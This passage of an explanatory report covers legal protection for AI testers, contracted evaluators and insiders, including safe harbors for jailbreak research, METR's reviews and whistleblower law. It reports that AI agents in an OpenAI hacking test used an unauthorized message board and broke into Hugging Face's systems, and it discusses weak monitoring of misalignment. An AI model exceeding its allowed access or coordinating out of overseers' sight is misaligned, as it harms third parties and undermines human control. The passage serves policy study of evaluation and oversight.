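AI developers ban accounts on a much larger scale than these promises were written for. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The company had no general appeals process in the 2024 comparison but now has one. Users filed 398,000 appeals over the same six months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. These figures cover all users and do not show how many researchers lost accounts.

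### Could a tester enforce these promises?

A company that publicly invites tests on stated terms may form a contract with the people who follow them. Even without a contract, an American court can enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on. Cohen used that rule against the newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret. A tester would more often use the promise as a defense, since a developer that authorized a test would struggle to claim that it was unauthorized access.

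The wording affects how much a tester can rely on the promise. If the developer alone decides whether a tester acted in good faith, it can argue that the tester never qualified. The tester might respond that courts often require companies to use such discretion honestly, but would need evidence that the developer had not. Anthropic's terms keep flaws that testers have already disclosed under the policy in force at the time of disclosure, but give no such assurance to a tester who is still working when the policy changes.

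The 2024 proposal acknowledges that even an enforceable promise cannot protect researchers from criminal charges. Producing some material, such as sexual images of children, can be a crime even if the purpose is to test a safeguard. Researchers who test such safeguards need protection from a statute or a clear policy from prosecutors.

### HackerOne's standard promise

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can add to their programs. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if a third party sues them over authorized work. The safe harbor applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls.

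HackerOne's safe harbor covers attempts to bypass an AI system's safety measures and tests for unintended outputs. The Justice Department's charging policy may not cover this work, and many developers' own programs exclude it.

Under HackerOne's guidance, a company also should not decide on its own whether a researcher acted in good faith. The two should try to agree, and otherwise look to best practices. The company should not withdraw protection retroactively without clear evidence of bad faith. But the guidance states these principles for security research, and it does not name anyone to settle disputes.

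HackerOne automatically enables its older safe harbor for security research in new programs, but companies have to opt in to its AI safe harbor. Once a company opts in, only HackerOne staff can turn it off. Enabling the AI safe harbor by default could have reached many companies, since pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted 590 programs visible to a logged-in researcher in May.

The launch announcement listed Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs as HackerOne customers but did not name any adopters of the AI safe harbor. The field for the AI safe harbor is blank in the public record of Anthropic's May 2026 terms, which suggests that Anthropic had not adopted it. HackerOne displays a badge on the page of each company that adopts the safe harbor, so researchers can check a particular program. They also need to check which products are in scope, because adopting the safe harbor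 does not add products to the scope.

### Proposals for binding rules

A law could protect testers even when a developer has not promised them a safe harbor. The 2025 California frontier policy report recommended safe harbors for third-party AI evaluators similar to those for security researchers. One of its lead authors, Rishi Bommasani, also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, so the report is not an independent endorsement of it.

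California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, did not adopt that recommendation. It requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not stop developers from suing or suspending uninvited testers. At the federal level, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) noted that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research, and it does not appear to have done so since.

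*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that independent auditors examine leading developers using secure access to non-public information. This access could reveal problems that nobody can find from an ordinary account, but only a small number of approved auditors would have it, so uninvited researchers would still need a safe harbor.

The EU has come closest to the 2024 proposal. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to give independent external evaluators access to their most capable models for monitoring after release. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the findings.

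Evaluators lose this protection if they intentionally disrupt the model, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure policy, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is much better for testers than waiting indefinitely for written confirmation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025, while Meta refused to sign the code.

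"Technical" retaliation presumably includes suspending an account, so the code covers both parts of the 2024 proposal. The main limitation is that developers select the evaluators from applicants under published criteria, so someone who just opens an account may not qualify. The code concentrates on systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so it may not cover a study of everyday bias. The European Commission supervises compliance, and it is unclear whether an evaluator could enforce the promise in a national court.

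The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The right covers only services that the European Commission has designated, which generally need at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A request could cover an AI feature inside a designated social network or search engine, but a separate chatbot would first need its own designation. Even then, the right to data would not permit a researcher to jailbreak the model.

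### Shared flaw reports

A jailbreak that works on one model may work on several, but each developer has its own reporting address and conditions. Anthropic's old disclosure program told researchers to send a separate report to every affected organization. FLARE-AI brought shared flaw reporting to AI systems in June 2026. Shared reporting is meant to spare testers from filing repeated reports and to help warnings reach every developer that needs them.

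A shared report could also support a tester's claim of good faith. Its dated record of what the tester found and when each developer learned of it would help settle disputes over whether the tester published too early. This would be particularly useful for biased answers and other flaws that bounties exclude.

Only a developer can waive its own right to sue or suspend a tester. Without such a waiver, a tester who shares a report with several companies may simply be admitting to a breach of each company's terms. Shared reporting therefore works best with a safe harbor. HackerOne lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a proposal for third-party flaw disclosure, among the recommendations behind its AI promise.

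### Would a safe harbor help criminals?

Developers already have trouble telling researchers from criminals by their prompts. They can object that a safe harbor would make this harder, because criminals would also claim to be doing research if that claim kept their accounts open.

Longpre and his co-authors have a convincing reply for the legal safe harbor. The developer would give up only its right to sue people who had followed its rules. It would judge researchers by what they did, and anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose protection. Someone who sold the malware could not avoid a lawsuit by calling the sale research, and prosecutors could still bring charges.

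Review after the fact is less satisfactory for accounts, because the developer has to decide whether to cut someone off while the person is still using the model. The proposal therefore sketches a registration system:

1. Before testing, researchers register their names, institution, research topics and timetable, along with the API key that identifies their automated requests.
2. If the developer's monitoring flags an account, staff check it against the register. They can suspend an unregistered account as usual.
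3. For a registered account, they check whether the institution is on an agreed list, whether the prompts fit the stated plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
4. If the developer still has concerns, it can suspend the account and contact the institution. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision within about 30 days.

Universities and nonprofits could instead approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse of their API keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. A university that might lose access for all its researchers would have a strong reason to screen them carefully.

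Registration should make it harder for criminals to pose as researchers, although they could still register with a stolen university account. The extra work looks manageable for a large developer. Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in six months come to about 2,200 a day, and registered researchers would probably add very few.

The burden would fall mainly on testers without an institution. Southen is an artist, so an appeals process that starts with a university department would not have suited him. Registration also lets the developer identify testers' accounts, and the developer could then watch them more closely or give them a safer version of the model. To avoid this kind of problem, *Consumer Reports* buys its test products anonymously in shops.

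Longpre and his co-authors conceded that they had not fully engaged with the counterarguments and that the risk of misuse needed more empirical study. In the meantime, developers could base the conditions for protection on how dangerous a test's output could be. A test for bias or bad medical advice produces little that a criminal could use, so developers could protect the testers without requiring them to register. Registration makes more sense for tests that might produce working malware or instructions for a biological weapon. OpenAI already screens researchers for its private campaigns on biological risk, but an independent body would be less likely to exclude the company's critics.

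## What protects an evaluator who works under an agreement with the developer?

An evaluator who tests a model with the developer's permission faces little risk under hacking law, and a negotiated agreement usually replaces the terms of service that would have forbidden the test. In exchange, the developer gains influence over what the evaluator examines and publishes. The evaluator's protection then depends largely on the wording of the contract, because the law offers few other safeguards. The Consumer Review Fairness Act does not cover negotiated terms, and under *Cohen v. Cowles Media* a developer can sue over a broken promise of secrecy even if everything the evaluator published was true.

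The agreement also binds only the parties that signed it. A customer who relied on a favorable report can still sue the evaluator, as investors have sued credit rating agencies and a shopper sued the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*.

### The main clauses

Permission covers only the systems and methods within the agreed scope. Suppose a developer lets an evaluator test a monitoring system, and the evaluator opens a training database that the agreement does not mention. Under *Van Buren*, the database may count as an off-limits part of the computer, and the invitation to test may be no defense. A narrow scope can also keep the evaluator from finding the problem they came to find. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, plus a procedure for requesting more in which the developer must give reasons for any refusal. Brundage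 and colleagues add that auditors should choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company picked.

Confidentiality clauses typically restrict copying and govern what happens to the evaluator's notes. Charnock and colleagues also suggest company-managed laptops and activity logs, which let a developer open more of its systems because evaluators can take less information away. But if the developer keeps all the notes, an evaluator may later be unable to prove what it saw. One solution is to deposit a copy with a neutral party. Confidentiality clauses also need exceptions for whistleblowing and court orders. Charnock and colleagues propose that an evaluator who receives a court order warn the developer where the law allows and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

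Secrecy can also weaken an evaluator's defense against a defamation suit, because an evaluator who relied on confidential logs cannot show readers the facts behind its opinions. The developer would struggle to sue over a text it had approved, because consent is a defense to defamation. But the evaluator could not use that defense against a rival developer that the same report portrays unfavorably, because the rival did not approve the text.

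The developer's right to review the report before publication can take several forms. A right to point out factual errors is harmless and often useful, as the misconfigured CrowdStrike test showed. A right to redact is reasonable if the contract limits the grounds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed four: security sensitivity, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and other companies' secrets. Under his proposal, a developer could not remove a finding because it was unfavorable. A veto lets the developer suppress the whole report. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an "exit clause," which would let the developer block publication of the findings but not of the assessment's existence, purpose or dates. They think it might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they prefer a guarantee that developers cannot block findings. All these rights need a deadline, since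 a developer could otherwise block a report by never finishing its review.

A safe harbor in the contract protects the evaluator from legal action by the developer, provided the work was in good faith and within scope. It doesn't prevent claims by outsiders, such as a user whose conversations appeared in the logs or the owner of a system that an AI agent attacked during the test. The evaluator needs an indemnity for those claims, which is the developer's promise to pay if someone else sues. A developer could fairly refuse to cover the evaluator's own carelessness. Insurance may not cover what the developer doesn't, because insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues urged governments to decide those requests quickly.

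A developer that can cancel the agreement at will can end an investigation that might embarrass it. The agreement should therefore list the grounds for cutting off access, such as a security breach, and let the evaluator publish what it had found by then. Fixed end dates cause a milder version of the same problem, because the evaluator may run out of time to follow up an unexpected finding.

The worst payment term is a fee that depends on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose standards Charnock and colleagues cite, rules out such fees. An evaluator paid a flat fee still hopes for more work from the developer, and a developer can look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

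### METR's publication terms

METR has disclosed more about its agreements than most evaluators. It relies on donations and does not take payment from developers for its assessments, though it accepts free access to their models. It therefore depends on developers mainly for access, which they can withdraw more quickly than a donor can withdraw a grant.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence about the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside the companies. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states at the top that it mentions every important redaction, but Charnock and colleagues point out that METR removed some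 supporting context without marking each omission.

Anthropic has also let METR compare its public risk reports with fuller versions. The company supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for a review that METR (2025) published in October. In another review, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasons for each of five redactions. This is a good use of an evaluator, because readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

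METR has published disagreements under these terms. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR later updated its review, expecting Anthropic to revise the report.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

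The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI added the last one, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation. OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident on the same day (Fortune, 2026), which the investigators had not seen beforehand.

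The investigators were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they noted in a draft that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The freedom to describe gaps in its evidence can therefore help an evaluator even when its contract gives it no right to more data, because the developer may choose to fill a gap rather than have readers learn of it.

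*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics faulted OpenAI for giving METR too little time and access. The investigators' account partly supports the complaint. They could not query the main model involved, although OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. They could request infrastructure data but not retrieve it themselves. They also had more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

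The narrow scope was a more serious limitation than the short time for reading. Even six months spent on only those seven questions would not have established whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

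The investigators also admitted they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. A contract cannot easily remove this pressure. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been different without that pressure. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation, was one of the three researchers the company later dismissed.

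### The October and November reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and says that Anthropic made no redactions. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not change its conclusions.

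Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to believe Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could tell readers this but not show them the examples.

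Readers have to take such a judgment on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. Cotra was one of the investigators at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity. The argument is persuasive for evidence that a company could safely release. When release would reveal an unfixed weakness in a monitoring system, an evaluator's opinion is still much better than the company's word alone.

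The review shows that Anthropic tolerated criticism it could have blocked. It is weaker evidence about how developers use vetoes in general, because the public sees only the reviews that developers allow, and those don't show how many others were vetoed.

Anthropic had already announced different terms for later work in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It promised a METR team access similar to an employee's and said that METR would publish its results. It also said that evaluators should not hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their analysis.

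The terms of the next review were better for METR. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Other evaluators could ask for the same disclosure right. A developer would give up little by granting it, because using it reveals no secrets.

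### Credit ratings as opinions

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Like many evaluators, they often see confidential information and reduce it to a short conclusion, such as AAA. Borrowers usually pay them. For years the agencies defeated lawsuits by arguing that a rating is an opinion about the future.

The argument worked well against borrowers who disliked their ratings. In *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's* (1999), a Colorado school district had hired other agencies to rate its bonds, but Moody's published its own negative assessment while the bonds were on sale. A federal appeals court held that the assessment was protected opinion because the district had not identified a provably false statement in it.

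*Compuware v. Moody's* (2007) is closer to an AI evaluation, because Compuware, a software company, had paid for its rating. After Moody's downgraded it, Compuware sued for defamation and breach of contract, alleging that Moody's had done the work badly. The Sixth Circuit required proof of actual malice for both claims. A developer that hires an evaluator and then sues over a careless, damaging report could have to prove actual malice too. It could still sue an evaluator who broke a specific promise, for instance by publishing a trade secret.

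The agencies did less well against investors who had relied on ratings that were too high. *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009) concerned notes issued by Cheyne, an investment fund that held mortgage-related assets and collapsed in 2007. Investors accused Moody's and Standard & Poor's of fraud. They alleged that the agencies had helped structure the fund and would earn their full fees only if the notes received the desired ratings.

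Judge Shira Scheindlin of the federal court in Manhattan let the fraud claim proceed against both agencies. She had two main reasons:

- **The audience was small.** The agencies had provided the ratings to a select group of investors, not to the public at large, so the strong First Amendment protection for speech on public issues did not apply. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), about a false credit report that went to five subscribers.
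- **An opinion can mislead.** A rating implies that the agency believes it and has some factual basis for it. Investors could sue if the agencies had not genuinely believed their ratings. A standard warning that ratings are only opinions did not defeat the claim at that stage.

The parties settled in 2013, so no jury decided whether the agencies had committed fraud. A California case went further by allowing a claim for carelessness. CalPERS, the state's public pension fund, had lost money on highly rated notes from Cheyne and two similar funds. In 2014 a state appeals court agreed that the ratings were speech on a public issue but refused to dismiss the suit under the anti-SLAPP law. It found that CalPERS had shown a sufficient chance of proving negligent misrepresentation, which means making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it. Standard & Poor's later paid CalPERS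 $125 million, and Moody's paid $130 million.

### What Congress changed in 2010

After the financial crisis, Congress declared in the Dodd-Frank Act that rating agencies' work was "fundamentally commercial" and that they should meet the same standards of liability as auditors and securities analysts. Investors who sue an agency for securities fraud must allege a guilty state of mind. They can now do so by stating facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security or to verify the facts about it with independent sources.

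The Act also removed a rule that had shielded agencies from liability as experts when a company quoted their ratings in the official documents for a sale of securities. The agencies then refused to let companies quote their ratings. Some sales of asset-backed bonds were required to include a quoted rating and could not go ahead without one. Within days, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission said they would not enforce this requirement, and they later extended this relief indefinitely.

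Dodd-Frank does not cover AI evaluators, but legislators who want to hold evaluators liable risk a refusal like the agencies'. Evaluators can also decline to work, and developers may then have no outside assessment to show anyone.

The comparison with rating agencies fits a commercial auditor better than it fits METR. METR publishes its reasoning at length, takes no fee and did not help build the models it reviewed. An auditor that a developer pays to write a confidential report for investors or insurers would be in much the same position as the agencies in the *Abu Dhabi* case. The main difference is that bad ratings cost investors money, while an unsafe AI system can also injure people. American courts are generally more willing to allow negligence claims for injuries than for purely financial losses.

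### The Good Housekeeping seal

Zayda Hanberry, the plaintiff in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), bought a pair of shoes advertised in *Good Housekeeping* with the magazine's seal of approval. She slipped on a vinyl floor and was hurt. She sued the companies that had made and sold the shoes, as well as Hearst, the magazine's publisher. The magazine had told readers that it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good ones. Hanberry claimed that the shoes were dangerously slippery on vinyl and that Hearst had either not tested them or tested them carelessly.

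The trial court dismissed the claims against Hearst, but a California appeals court revived the negligent misrepresentation claim. Hanberry could sue without a contract with Hearst because the publisher had presented itself as an independent expert and profited from the seal, which made its magazine and advertising more valuable. Hearst could not defend the endorsement as mere opinion, because it had implied that it knew more about the product than its readers did.

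The court also limited the claim. Readers could infer only that Hearst had examined samples and found the general design and materials satisfactory. Hearst was therefore not responsible for a single bad pair caused by a manufacturing mistake, and Hanberry had to show carelessness to hold it liable.

That limit is hard to apply to AI. Every user of a model version gets the same software, so a dangerous tendency looks like a design defect. But the model may give a harmful answer only once in 10,000 conversations, which looks more like the single bad pair. A careful evaluator could easily miss it without being negligent.

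*Hanberry* applies best to an evaluator who awards a badge for a developer to use in advertising, and poorly to one who writes a long technical report with stated limitations. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified with an encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, but noted that a publisher could take on such a duty by guaranteeing the contents. A "certified safe" badge comes close to such a guarantee.

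### Who could sue over a report that is too favorable?

Evaluators will probably issue more favorable results as audits become routine. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Customers and insurers will want to see the audit results.

In the earlier invented example, a chatbot gave 120 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts. Suppose the developer had hired the nonprofit to run that test, and the nonprofit's automated grader missed 100 of the unsafe answers. The nonprofit reports a failure rate of 2% instead of 12%. The developer sends the report to a hospital group, which signs a $5 million contract. The chatbot then gives dangerous advice, a patient is injured, and the hospitals abandon the chatbot.

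The hospital group's case would depend on what the nonprofit knew. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court ruled that an auditor is liable for negligent misrepresentation only to the limited group of people it intended to influence. If the developer had told the nonprofit that the report was for hospitals, the hospital group could argue that it was one of the intended readers. It would still have to show that the nonprofit's reliance on the grader was unreasonable, which would be easy if nobody had checked a sample of the grades. If the nonprofit had instead posted the report on its website for anyone to read, the hospital group would have a weaker claim and the nonprofit would have a better First Amendment defense.

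The patient would have more trouble suing the nonprofit. Hanberry said she had relied on the seal, but the patient had never seen the report. A court might still hold the nonprofit responsible if it had taken on the developer's job of keeping users safe, but one test before a sale would probably not be enough. The patient would do better to sue the developer or the hospital.

A cap on damages in the evaluation agreement would limit what the developer could claim from the nonprofit, but it would not bind the hospital group or the patient. The evaluator therefore also needs terms that restrict how the developer uses the report, including terms that bar it from quoting the score without the limitations or showing a private report to buyers. A statement that outsiders should not rely on the report also helps, although a similar warning did not get the case against the rating agencies dismissed.

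Careful wording reduces the risk further. After a test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, an evaluator can accurately write "We found no unsafe answers in 1,000 prompts", but writing "the model is safe" would make a promise that the test doesn't support. The 95% upper limit on the model's failure rate is about 0.3%, because a model that failed that often would still have about a 5% chance of giving no unsafe answers in the test. On a service that handles 10 million similar prompts a day, a 0.3% failure rate would produce about 30,000 unsafe answers daily.

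Evaluators should also state the conditions under which their conclusions expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that conclusions lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold, which can happen within days or weeks. They also want reports to state how much the auditor relied on information from the company. If the hospital group had known that the 2% figure applied only to the March version and that no person had checked the grades, it would have had more reason to run its own test.

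Some liability for favorable results is desirable because a commissioned evaluator can lose access and future work over a harsh report, while a lenient one pleases the developer. The Dodd-Frank standard of a knowing or reckless failure to investigate would suit AI evaluators better than liability for every careless mistake. Under that standard, the nonprofit would not be liable if it had checked a reasonable sample of grades that happened to miss the errors, but it would be if it had ignored signs that the grader was failing.

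## Is an insider protected when telling outsiders about a safety problem?

An evaluator who works under an agreement mostly sees what the developer chooses to show, and sometimes only an employee can point out what is missing. In the United States, that employee usually has no legal protection for doing so. Employers can generally fire people for any reason that no law or contract forbids, and the laws against retaliation mostly protect employees who report problems to the government or to managers inside the company. An engineer who takes evidence of a safety problem to a newspaper or a private safety group can be fired and sued. European and British laws protect more disclosures to outsiders, but only under certain conditions.

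### Who may report, and about what

A law protects an insider only if it covers that kind of insider, the subject of the report and the recipient. The insider must also show that the report contributed to any punishment they received.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. The act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules or several kinds of fraud. They are protected even if they are wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. The report has to go to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or someone working for the employer who has authority to investigate.

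In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the Act also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds, which fell under the Act but had no employees of their own. Both said their employers had punished them for raising concerns about the funds. Without this ruling, an accounting firm could fire its staff for reporting fraud by a client like Enron. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could let a babysitter sue a parent who works for a public company.

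*Lawson* is important for evaluators' employees because evaluators are often private organizations that test models for public companies. Suppose Microsoft hires a laboratory, and one of the laboratory's employees tells the SEC that Microsoft is misleading investors about a model's safety. The laboratory could not lawfully fire the employee for that report. But the Act does not protect the laboratory's contract, so the laboratory would probably have no claim if Microsoft stopped hiring it. It is unclear whether a nonprofit that takes no payment from developers, such as METR, counts as a contractor.

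The limit to fraud leaves out many safety problems. For example, former OpenAI employees said in 2024 that the deployment of GPT-4 in India had violated the company's internal safety procedures. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give a more serious example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned the government in advance that the company's agents could escape their test and reach Hugging Face's systems. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers "substantial and specific" dangers, but only when government employees report them.

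An insider can sometimes get around this gap by showing that a safety problem also involves fraud. If a public company assures investors that it monitors its agents closely, an employee who knows that it doesn't may be able to report a securities violation. This approach doesn't work if the company has made no assurances to investors.

### Reports to the wrong person

Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann were auditors at Boeing who checked the computer controls behind its financial reporting. They thought Boeing's auditing was deficient and spoke to a reporter at the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, which published an article in 2007. Boeing fired them both. They argued that Sarbanes-Oxley protected them because a news story may lead Congress or a regulator to act.

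The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011). The court reasoned that the Act protects employees who disclose information "only to" the three kinds of recipient it lists, according to *Whistleblowers not protected for leaks to the media*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The auditors might have kept their protection by sending the same information to the SEC.

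Paul Somers, a vice president at the real estate company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which offers double back pay and lets employees go directly to court. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC, and he had not done so. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to managers, but Somers had missed its 180-day deadline for filing a complaint with the Labor Department. An employee of an AI company who follows the common advice to tell a manager first therefore starts with the weaker protection of Sarbanes-Oxley and must meet its filing deadline.

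A more recent case involved Joshua Callington, an employee of the testing company UL who carried out more than 120 audits of working conditions at suppliers. In September 2023 he contacted a *New York Times* journalist, and that December he was a named source in an article about auditors who had failed to detect child labor. UL found that he had copied more than 76,000 documents and given some to the newspaper. It fired him and sued him for breach of his confidentiality agreements and theft of trade secrets, among other claims.

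Callington asked the court to strike the suit under Oregon's anti-SLAPP law. Judge Andrea Wood agreed in August 2025 that he had spoken on a matter of public interest. But she found that whistleblower laws established no public policy protecting him from liability for giving UL's confidential information to the press, according to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025). The outcome might have been different if he had given a few relevant documents to a labor regulator. An employee of an AI evaluator who is unhappy that a test was suppressed would be in much the same position as Callington.

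Federal trade secret law allows insiders to show a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The lawyer can help decide which documents a regulator needs. This exception does not cover showing the secret to a private evaluator.

### Going to the press before the SEC

In October 2026, several reports said that a whistleblower who had gone to a journalist first had lost in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The case was about a reward, not a firing. When a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC can pay the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money.

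The man had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. He gave the same information to the SEC only when its investigation was well under way, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*. Jones (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers*, reports that the judges ruled against him two to one in September because his late submission had not contributed to the enforcement action, even though his disclosure to the journalist had started the investigation. The ruling is probably *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), which the D.C. Circuit filed under seal on September 1.

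The same court had decided a similar case in April and published its reasons. Another John Doe gave the news media information about misconduct at a large company, and the SEC opened an investigation after its staff read the stories. A congressional committee contacted him within days, and the SEC in the following months. He cooperated but did not submit the SEC's official tip form until more than eleven months after its staff first approached him. The SEC refused him an award because it treats information as voluntary only if someone provides it before officials ask for it.

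In *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Judith Rogers upheld that refusal (Rogers, 2026). She answered Doe's First Amendment argument by noting that he lost the award for failing to tell the SEC in time, not for telling the press. He could have told both at once. But she ordered the SEC to reconsider his request for an exemption, because the agency had dismissed it in a footnote without explaining why it had granted exemptions to others. In August, Doe asked the Supreme Court for more time to seek its review.

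These rulings do not forbid insiders to talk to journalists, but to keep an award possible, an AI employee who suspects securities fraud should send the SEC its form before speaking to a reporter, or on the same day. Sending the form would not stop the employer from firing the employee for speaking to the reporter.

Jones, who once managed Florida's COVID-19 data dashboard, says the state fired her one working day after she told her supervisor in writing that she was considering a whistleblower complaint. By her account, a Florida appeals court ruled against her in July 2026 because she had not yet filed the complaint when she was fired. She has appealed.

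### OpenAI's 2024 agreements and the SEC's rule

A contract can silence insiders even when a law would protect them. In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage that May, OpenAI released former employees from the terms.

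In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* printed the text.

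The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against people who criticize them over risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. A body like METR could have filled that last role. Under their proposal, employees could go public with confidential information about risks only if other processes had failed. AIWI, a group that supports AI insiders, says Kokotajlo's decision to speak out helped start the movement behind the letter.

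SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, already limits agreements of this kind. It bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to communicate directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule through the wording of an agreement alone. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it could discipline them for discussing the matter without its lawyers' approval, although the SEC did not know of anyone whom the warning had stopped.

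By Arnold & Porter's count, the SEC had brought 34 cases over restrictive agreements by December 2025, against both private and public companies. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from contacting regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower awards.

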